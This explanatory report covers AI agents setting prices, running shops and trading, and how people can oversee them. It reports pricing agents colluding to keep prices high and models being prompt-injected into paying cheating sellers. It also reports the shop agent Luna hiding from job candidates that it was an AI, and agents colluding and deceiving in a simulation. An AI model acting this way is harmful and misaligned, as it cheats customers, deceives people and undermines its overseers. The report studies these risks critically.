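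Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether language models behave similarly when sellers differ. Agents running the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices over many rounds, seeing their own sales and profits but not the formula for customer demand. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-term" agents to do so over a short one.

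| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-term agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-term | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One large and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Adding sellers helped customers only once there were at least four. Keppo and colleagues suggest restricting data-sharing and encouraging a variety of algorithms, which regulators and marketplace operators would have to decide.

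In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers offered identical products and the cheapest won every customer, which should push prices close to cost. With older learning algorithms, prices mostly did fall to that level. Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every round after reading the full price history, including their rivals' prices. They moved towards competitive prices when they read only a summary of their own profits and updated a spread of possible prices every 25 rounds.

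The second arrangement also costs less to run because it calls the model less often, so an engineer trying to save computing costs might unintentionally lower the prices customers pay. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a company deploys an agent as well as the agent's model and prompt.

Somebody has to watch the prices agents set as well as read their reasoning, because an accurate account of a pricing decision can still describe a price that is bad for customers. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market.

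Agents can also push prices too low. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms, all run by the same model, selling one product for 365 days to customers who each compared three firms. Across three runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 13 of 15 firms (87%) went bankrupt after undercutting one another below cost, and the survivors then charged more than three times what the product cost them. In the same number of runs, 10 firms (67%) went bankrupt with GPT 5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the gap between models is large.

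Telling all five firms to keep prices above cost reduced the bankruptcy rate of firms run by Gemini to 7%. But when customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed even with that instruction, whichever model ran them. This is a problem for shopping agents because they are promoted as being able to compare every shop.

### Cascades and who can stop a market

Automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off US share values in 15 minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) describes it as a cascade in which traders that responded correctly to their own inputs amplified a shock none of them had caused alone. It also reports that a crash of similar size deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% with 400 agents, although there was no attacker and no agent was compromised.

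Ordinary shopping could produce something similar. If an energy supplier cuts its price slightly, thousands of customers' agents may switch to it within minutes. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, the agents all leave for the next-cheapest supplier, and the same thing happens there.

A circuit breaker interrupts this kind of loop by pausing trade when a measure crosses a preset limit. Under rules that took effect in 2013, for example, US stock exchanges generally stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close. An agent marketplace could track how many customers switch supplier each minute, then slow orders and eventually halt them as that number rises. It could also briefly delay every order to give people and other agents time to react.

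An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it, and a company that runs an agent marketplace can do so for the same reason. No one can halt all trading when agents deal directly with each other across the web. Each company can withdraw its own agents, but one that does so alone loses business and may not stop the cascade.

Even where an operator exists, people are too slow to make the first decision. Tomašev and colleagues propose that software watch the market and flag anomalies, a second automated system freeze suspicious accounts or transactions, and people review only the hardest cases. The mechanism that stops the agents has to operate outside them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* audited published trading agents and found that none enforced a stop-loss, a rule that limits losses, outside the language model.

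People still choose the limits in advance. The Gradient Institute would keep them secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. Stock exchanges publish their limits so that traders can plan. A limit on sudden price moves would miss collusion, because colluding sellers can keep prices high and steady. To detect collusion, the institute suggests watching for sellers whose prices move together, though this also happens among honest sellers when their costs rise.

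After a halt, people have to decide when to reopen the market and whether the frozen orders still stand. If the clinic's glove order is one of them, the manager needs to know before 1 March whether it stands.

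## What happened when agents ran shops and markets

Most of the agent markets described so far exist only as proposals or simulations, but since 2025 a few trials have let agents trade real goods and run real shops. Almost all the evidence comes from two companies with a stake in the results. Anthropic develops the Claude models that the agents mostly ran on, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses.

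### A market where nobody could step in

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that Anthropic opened in December 2025 for staff at its San Francisco office, where agents did all the haggling. Each of 69 employees got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without checking with the people they represented. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

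The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, and participants did not learn which until they had filled in a survey. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

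The stronger model got better prices. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap was more than a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. These estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may overstate the price advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

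Participants' instructions affected results less than the model they were given. Some participants told their agents to open with very low offers, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview, and the rest was not statistically significant. Someone with the weaker model therefore had no obvious way to get equally good deals by giving it better instructions, although Anthropic cites other research in which prompting did affect results.

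### Losses that nobody complains about

Participants barely noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. They had seen the results of all four runs side by side, while an ordinary shopper sees only one.

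This evidence is weaker than the price data. With only 28 people, a 17–11 split can't show whether participants could tell the models apart. An average near 4 could also come from a mix of deals that were unfair to one side and deals that were unfair to the other. The participants were volunteers at an AI company, trading with colleagues and spending money from their employer, so they may not have cared much about $3. None of them lost money by having Haiku, because the real run used only Opus.

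Still, a loss that people do not notice is a problem for accountability, because most remedies in commerce, such as refunds, bad reviews and lawsuits, start with a customer who thinks something went wrong. Someone who sells a bike for $38 and is happy with the price will not seek any of them, and even a seller who had doubts might not think $27 worth a dispute.

If a shopping app gave a million customers a weaker model and each overpaid by $2.45 on one purchase, the customers would lose $2.45 million to sellers. Only someone who could compare many deals, such as the app's provider or an outside auditor, would be likely to notice the overpayment. The provider has the data but may have little reason to check it.

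### Quick sellers and dishonest ones

Anthropic did not make its market especially competitive or hostile, but researchers at Microsoft simulated harsher conditions. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues had customers' agents search for restaurants and home-improvement firms, question the businesses' agents, and pay for one of the offers.

The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search tool had already found the right businesses, but did much worse under realistic search conditions. Every model also tended to accept the first offer, so answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A customer whose agent does this may get an acceptable dinner and never learn that a better one was available, so here too the customer would see no reason to complain.

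The Microsoft team also let some businesses cheat with fake credentials, false claims of popularity and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and some smaller open models sent all their payments to the cheats. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but customers usually can't tell which model their shopping app uses.

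### An office shop with a great many supervisors

Project Vend began in early 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler.

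The shop lost money, and Anthropic lists many of the agent's mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days. For part of 1 April, it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

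In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, loss-making weeks became rare and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the model, the instructions and the tools over the same period, so the results can't show how much each change helped.

Anthropic counts set procedures among the most useful changes. The agent had to research the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product. Its prices rose and its promised waits got longer, but both were more realistic. The agent could also always see what each item had cost and could collect payment before placing an order. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to check each purchase.

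The companies also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the shop may have made money in spite of its supervisor. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, and they sometimes spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which only made custom merchandise, did better, partly because its job was clearly separate.

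Employees caught several errors the agents had missed. When one employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

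An ordinary shop can't count on customers like these, who worked for an AI company and enjoyed looking for the agent's weak points. Customers can also exploit the weak points they find. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters who tested one of the machines talked it into giving away its whole stock.

Andon Labs said in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. 유 (2026) reports in *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?* that the company's vending machines were making money by the end of 2025. Andon Labs then moved on to businesses that had to pay rent and wages.

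### A shop with a lease and employees

Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, then gave an agent called Luna a company credit card, a $100,000 budget and the goal of making a profit. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect the shop to make much money, according to SFist (2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December a screen in the shop listed Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2.

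The agent chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It also advertised jobs and interviewed candidates by phone. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it did not tell some of them that it was an AI, because it judged that telling them would make hiring harder. It then failed to schedule any staff for opening day. Another early mistake is in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

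Andon Labs staff still approved significant purchases at the shop, according to Moneywise, so Petersson's claim that these businesses have no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026) is an exaggeration. The company is also the workers' legal employer and has promised, "for now", to guarantee their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgment.

A post written in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, says that if the shop fails, the failure will belong to the agent, "not a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". But Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, so it would have to deal with the landlord and the workers if the shop closed.

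### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker, possibly the first time an AI manager had done so. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) shows that people were closely involved. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), a person delivered the news because Luna said it should come in a conversation.

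The AI boss was slow to dismiss the worker, although people often fear that an AI boss would be ruthless. Petersson thought a human manager would probably have done it much sooner. Another employee told Pirate Wires it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and was more worried that the shop was not making money. Because of the employment contract, there was a company to bring a claim against and a record of who had reviewed the decision if the dismissed worker wanted to contest it. An owner who let an agent dismiss people without review would still be the employer but might struggle to explain the decision.

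The clerks correct the agent day to day by not doing everything it asks. In an interview quoted by Slashdot, a clerk named Felix said, "It's almost like I'm running the store," with an AI that has a checklist. Felix sometimes ignores instructions to check the back room because that would leave the shop floor unattended. The agent has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked someone to pick it up. Felix still calls it a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off.

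### Results by December 2026

Andon Market has not made a profit. By mid-September its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate article quoted by Slashdot. The screen in KQED's photograph shows $26,247.21 without explanation. If that is the remaining balance, the shop spent money faster in the autumn than in its first five months. At the end of November, 유 reported that Andon Market and the company's café in Stockholm were unprofitable, with high rent and wages.

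An agent called Mona manages a café in Stockholm. During the first week, it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest orders on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in.

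These losses do not show how good the agents are at management, because there was no human-run shop to compare with. A person might also struggle to make money from a gift shop in an expensive district, and publicity probably brought in some extra customers. The trials are more useful as a record of the work people still had to do.

### Who noticed the errors and who paid

| | Project Deal | Project Vend | Andon Market |
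|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Each participant, in a short interview | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Who could intervene | Nobody once trading began | Staff at both companies | Andon Labs, and clerks who ignored bad instructions |
| Who noticed errors | Researchers comparing the four runs | Employees using the shop | Clerks, customers, reporters and Andon Labs |
| Who bore the cost | Participants, out of the $100 from Anthropic | The companies running the trial | Andon Labs |

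People mostly caught errors they could see or had the knowledge to recognise. A barista with 120 eggs and no stove could tell that something had gone wrong, and one employee caught an error because they happened to know about onion futures. A poor price is harder to spot because the item still arrives and works. In Project Deal, the researchers found the price gap only by running the same market several times, which a real market operator can't normally do.

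The companies that chose to run the trials bore the costs, either directly or through money they had given people to spend. This made mistakes easy to forgive and publish. A family business that let an agent run its stockroom would have to pay for the agent's mistakes itself, and it might have no one assigned to watch the agent.

The agents also had unusually generous human help. Engineers at Andon Labs knew how the agent worked and could tell it to search its own memory for a forgotten policy, but a shop owner might see only that an employee was often late and the manager was doing little about it. The published results don't include how many hours people spent helping, so it is unclear whether the agents saved any work overall.

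### Whether people can stay in the loop

Andon Labs expects businesses to do without this help. In its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, the company describes its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". The founders say they run the trials because they believe "this future is coming regardless", according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

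So far, Andon Labs' own shops don't support the claim that human review is a mirage. People stopped an illegal contract, checked purchases before any money was spent, and prompted a dismissal that the agent had put off for months. But the shops were easy to watch. A café with fewer than ten sales a day gives people plenty of time to review each decision, so it can't show whether they could keep up with a business that makes thousands of them. Project Deal is closer to the future Andon Labs has in mind, because its agents closed 186 deals without human approval. The price gap in its parallel runs suggests that people who stop reviewing their agents' deals may not notice what that costs them.

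Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the prediction. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents, and opened a waiting list. 유 reports that owners can set the general direction and follow progress through a managing agent called Andonos instead of dealing with the working agents. Andon Labs has seen agents collude and deceive in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several agents run competing businesses. 유 says the company still needs stronger automatic monitoring and better protection for secret keys.

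An owner who relied on Andonos would learn about the business mainly from another AI model. Project Vend's supervising agent was a poor check on the shopkeeper because the two shared a model and its weaknesses. A managing agent might miss fewer errors if it ran on a different model from the working agents or had to compare their reports with bank statements and delivery records. The owner would still need some information that did not come through the agents, such as from a weekly call to the barista.

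## How much of an agent's work a person can check

Someone could check every sale at the Stockholm café. But if a wholesaler's agents make 12,000 transactions a day, a supervisor who spends four minutes on each review can check 120 in eight hours, or 1%. If 0.5% of the transactions are wrong, there are 60 errors a day. A random 1% sample contains 0.6 of them on average, and on more than half of all days the sample contains none.

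Reviewing everything at that pace would take 100 supervisors. With only one, the wholesaler has to decide which 120 transactions that person sees.

### Random, risk-based and threshold review

Random review finds few errors, but it shows roughly how common they are. Over 20 working days, the supervisor reviews 2,400 transactions and should find about 12 errors. If the error rate quadrupled, the supervisor would find about 48 and know that something had changed.

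In risk-based review, software scores each transaction for warning signs, such as a new supplier or an unusual quantity, and the supervisor checks the transactions with the highest scores. Under a threshold rule, agents need approval for any purchase above a set amount.

Suppose 120 of the day's transactions are large purchases averaging $2,000, the other 11,880 average $40, and errors are equally common in both groups. Suppose also that the transactions with the highest risk scores are of average size and that 10% of them are wrong, 20 times the usual rate.

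| How the supervisor picks 120 transactions | Errors found, out of 60 | Value of those transactions, out of about $3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.6 | $36 |
| Highest risk scores | 12 | $715 |
| All purchases above the threshold | 0.6 | $1,200 |

Threshold review finds the expensive errors before any money moves, though it finds no more errors overall than random review. It misses small losses that add up, like the $2.45 that buyers with the weaker model overpaid in Project Deal. A risk score misses any kind of error that nobody thought to look for. The wholesaler could keep 20 of the 120 reviews random and use the errors found in them to improve the score.

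### Accurate agents can still be unpredictable

Risk-based review works only if people can tell in advance where an agent is likely to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how predictable failures are, along with other aspects of reliability, in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did general assistance tasks, such as web research, and simulated airline customer service, where they changed bookings and issued refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, and asked the agents how confident they were.

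One of their twelve measures is consistency, which an accuracy score doesn't capture. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Of two agents that are both 70% accurate, one that always succeeds at seven tasks out of ten and always fails at the other three has a consistency of 1, while one that succeeds 70% of the time at every task has a consistency of 0.16. A company could leave the first agent alone with the seven tasks it always completes, but it would have to watch the second all the time.

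Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who worked on the study, said in the talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that accuracy rose dramatically over the 24 months, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Customer service agents improved more than general assistants did. Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in every model.

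The results on confidence matter most for choosing what to review. If an agent is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help a supervisor choose which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had become better at reporting their average accuracy. The models had also generally become better at telling their own successes from their failures in customer service, but not on the general tasks.

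The customer service results come from only 26 tasks, because the researchers dropped the others in the original set over errors. They also used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and a different setup might have made the same models more or less reliable.

Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review because they differ in predictability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target. If the wholesaler faced the same difference, choosing the system that needs more review would add about 1,150 reviews a day, enough to occupy nearly ten supervisors.

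### What people miss when they do look

The calculations so far assume that the supervisor recognises every error in the sample. In practice, people often go along with an automated recommendation and stop checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants followed automated advice they would not have arrived at themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

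Better displays of an agent's work may not help people check it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies of people checking agents' work. Participants who read a long log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new design that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them more accurate.

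People who approve an agent's requests over and over can stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue." Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent on a coding task. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

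The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a real database. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole field, in which most studies either use artificial checking tasks or are conceptual. Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness.

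Evidence from ordinary use is at least consistent with this. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of this autonomy may reflect well-founded trust.

If the wholesaler's supervisor were no more alert than the testers, random review would catch about one error every 12 working days. Companies still depend on this kind of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

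### A model of what people can afford to check

In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), AI takes over a task when it can do the task for less than a person's wage. People check the result only if checking costs less than somebody is willing to pay for it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `i` | A task, placed on a scale from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest) |
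| `K_C` | Computing power, combined with the knowledge AI systems can reuse |
| `c_A(i)` | Cost to automate the task: `i / K_C` |
| `w` | The wage, both for doing the task and for checking it |
| `t_fb(i)` | Feedback latency, the time until it is clear whether the task went well |
| `S_nm` | The stock of human experience available for checking |
| `c_H(i)` | Cost to verify the task: `w × t_fb(i) / S_nm` |
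| `B` | Verification budget, the most anyone will pay to check the task |
| `m_A` | Automatable share: the share of all tasks where `c_A(i)` is below `w` |
| `m_H` | Share of all tasks that people can afford to check, where `c_H(i)` is below `B` |
| `s_v` | Verifiable share: the share of all tasks that pass both tests |
| `Δm` | Measurability gap: `m_A − m_H` |

With a wage of 1 and computing power of 0.6, AI is cheaper than people for 60% of tasks. If computing power rises to 0.9, the share rises to 90%. The cost of checking does not fall as computing power rises, because it depends on human experience and on how long results take to appear. Experienced people check faster but earn more, so each check gets more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

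Feedback latency is the most debatable part of the formula. The dental practice learns within days whether its paper towels fit the dispenser, but a three-year supply contract may take three years to go wrong. Catalini and colleagues count all that time as part of the burden of checking, because the person who approved the contract stays responsible for it throughout. Yet a buyer can often spot a missing cancellation clause in ten minutes, long before it does any harm. Nobody has measured how often such an early check would be enough.

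### The gap is not the unchecked share

The measurability gap can differ from the share of work that AI does and nobody can afford to check. Suppose AI is cheaper for 60% of tasks, people can afford to check 50%, and 30% of tasks meet both conditions. That leaves 30% of tasks for which AI is cheaper but people cannot afford to check the work.

| Share of all tasks | People can afford to check | Too expensive to check | Total |
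|---|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| People are cheaper | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

AI does 60% of all tasks, and half of its work, or 30% of all tasks, is unchecked. The gap between the share of tasks AI does and the share people can check, 60% minus 50%, is only 10 percentage points. It understates the problem because it also subtracts the 20% of tasks that people could check but still do themselves.

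Catalini and colleagues say the danger comes from `m_A − s_v`, the share of tasks that are automated but unchecked. As a rough gauge, they keep the gap between the share of tasks AI can do more cheaply and the share people can afford to check, because the two numbers converge as AI takes over nearly every task. Before then, the gauge can be badly wrong. If AI were cheaper for 50% of tasks and people could afford to check 50%, but only 20% met both conditions, the gap would be zero even though 30% of tasks were automated and unchecked. The model also uses the gap to set how fast agents' behaviour drifts from what people want, so it would predict no drift in this case.

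### Why companies leave work unchecked

Suppose a supervisor costs the wholesaler $300 a day, and each error wastes the full value of the transaction. Checking everything would cost $30,000 a day and prevent less than $3,600 in losses, so the wholesaler would be right not to do it, even if it bore every loss itself.

One supervisor working from the risk scores would prevent about $715 in losses, well above the supervisor's $300 cost. But if customers bear 80% of the losses, perhaps because they never notice them, the wholesaler saves only $143 and has no financial reason to employ the supervisor. Threshold review would save it $240, which is still less than $300.

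The model by Catalini and colleagues includes the share of the harm from its agents that a company has to pay for. As that share approaches zero, so does spending on checks, and companies deploy agents that nobody monitors. Competitors can also use the tools and lessons from a company's checking for free, which further weakens its incentive to check. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would strengthen that incentive by making companies pay for more of the harm.

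The model goes too far in counting agents' work as productive only if people can afford to verify it. Each check costs the wholesaler $2.50 and prevents about 30 cents of expected loss on an average transaction, so the model would count almost none of the wholesaler's transactions as productive, although 99.5% of them are correct. Unchecked work is a bigger worry where one error can cost far more than the transaction is worth, or where nobody knows the error rate.

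The model shows the direction of change if its assumptions hold. It can't be used to estimate how much work already goes unchecked without data on what companies spend on checking each kind of task and how much of the harm they pay for.

### Where the next checkers come from

Checkers need to know what a mistake looks like, and people mostly learn this by doing the work. A junior buyer who has handled a few thousand orders knows that one supplier's "box" holds 50 gloves and another's holds 100. If agents place the orders, fewer juniors learn this, and years later there are fewer seniors able to check the agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and describe it with an equation:

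`change in S_nm = T_m + T_sim − d × S_nm`

Experience settles at `(T_m + T_sim) / d`, where `T_m` is the share of people's time spent on routine work, `T_sim` is the share spent on deliberate practice, such as simulations, and `d` is the rate at which experience is lost as skills fade or people retire. If people spend 40% of their time on routine work, do no extra practice, and lose experience at a rate of 0.1, it settles at 4. If agents take over half the routine work, it falls to 2, and every check costs twice as much. Spending the freed 20% of time on practice would bring it back to 4, but somebody would have to pay for work that produces nothing to sell.

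The other reason is the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an agent's order, the correction becomes training data that helps the next agent work without the expert. Experts as a group might prefer to withhold what they know, but if one refuses, a competitor can take the fee. The knowledge's value to a developer depends on how much of it the corrections capture, and the capture rate in the model is an assumption rather than a measurement.

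The same corrections could also reduce the work of checking. Once someone writes down the rule about glove boxes, ordinary software can apply it to every order. In the model, automated tests like this count as part of doing the work, and human checking is by definition the checking that remains, so it is less surprising that human checking turns out to be the bottleneck.

Evidence on jobs is mixed. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. But AI as Normal Technology reports that employment has grown in radiology, despite a prediction a decade ago that the job would nearly vanish, and has stayed roughly stable in translation. It also says that the software companies it examined were under financial pressure when they blamed layoffs on AI.

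These findings can all be true, since total employment in an occupation can stay steady while companies hire fewer beginners. None of them shows that people who can check agents' work are becoming scarce. A shortage caused by weak hiring in 2025 would take years to appear, and companies could still avoid it by training people in other ways.

### Letting AI do the checking

The best evidence for automated checking comes from the Claude Code experiment. Anthropic ran the dangerous commands that testers had reviewed through an automated check, which blocked 89% of them and did equally well late in a session. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had blocked. Adding human review to the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

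Anthropic was testing its own product, and as Willison notes, the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. A buyer also needs to know how often the check stops harmless work, since one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

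Catalini and colleagues are much more pessimistic about AI checking AI. A checker trained similarly to the agent is likely to accept the same plausible mistakes, as Project Vend's supervising agent often did. They assume this makes behaviour drift much faster than under human checking, but they have no measurement of how much faster.

Suppose half of the wholesaler's 60 daily errors come from misreadings that the buying agent and an AI checker share. If the checker catches none of those and 90% of the rest, it stops 27 errors, far more than one supervisor can, and lets 33 through. But if the wholesaler tested the checker only on the other kind of error, the wholesaler would believe that only six were getting through, and might cancel the random human reviews that could reveal the other 27.

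DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, recommends that the process proposing an action never be its only approver and auditor. A second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Comparing an invoice with the order and the delivery note may help more, because that check does not depend on a model's judgement. But the comparison catches only errors that leave a mismatch in the records, so it would miss an overpriced order if the invoice shows the same price.

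### Setting the terms before the agent acts

Claude Code's users reject 3% of its requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that users' review is more useful before the work starts, although people may simply have more opinions about plans.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes a method based on this idea. If a person must approve every action, the agent loses its purpose, but reviewing only the totals afterwards can be too late. The paper's main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader might approve every refusal when looking at them one at a time, but would object to the overall pattern.

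The paper's remedy is a "normative agenda", a written statement of the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must ask a person. AP2's mandates mostly cover what the agent may and may not do. The dental practice's December mandate, for example, left out the consideration that the practice must not run out of towels. After each period of work, the person reviews the overall pattern of the agent's actions, compares it with the agenda, and revises the agenda.

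*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues instead that people need to judge a flexible agent's actions while it works, because nobody can list all the ways it might fail and thorough testing costs more than most companies can afford. An agenda can include triggers for bringing in a person at such moments, but only if somebody foresaw the warning signs. The wholesaler has 12,000 transactions a day, so it has little choice but to rely on these triggers for most of them.

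An agenda can also become a formality, with documents and regular reviews that change nothing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* acknowledges this risk and claims only that its method makes empty oversight easier to recognise. It also holds that nobody should deploy an agent that cannot be overseen in this way. The argument is philosophical, and experiments have not yet shown whether people who write agendas catch more problems than people who approve actions.

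### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

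The wholesaler's supervisor could easily end up in this position. Under random review, more than 59 of the day's 60 errors never reach the supervisor. If the company's procedures still describe all 12,000 transactions as "subject to human review", an angry customer or executive can blame the supervisor even for the errors that review missed.

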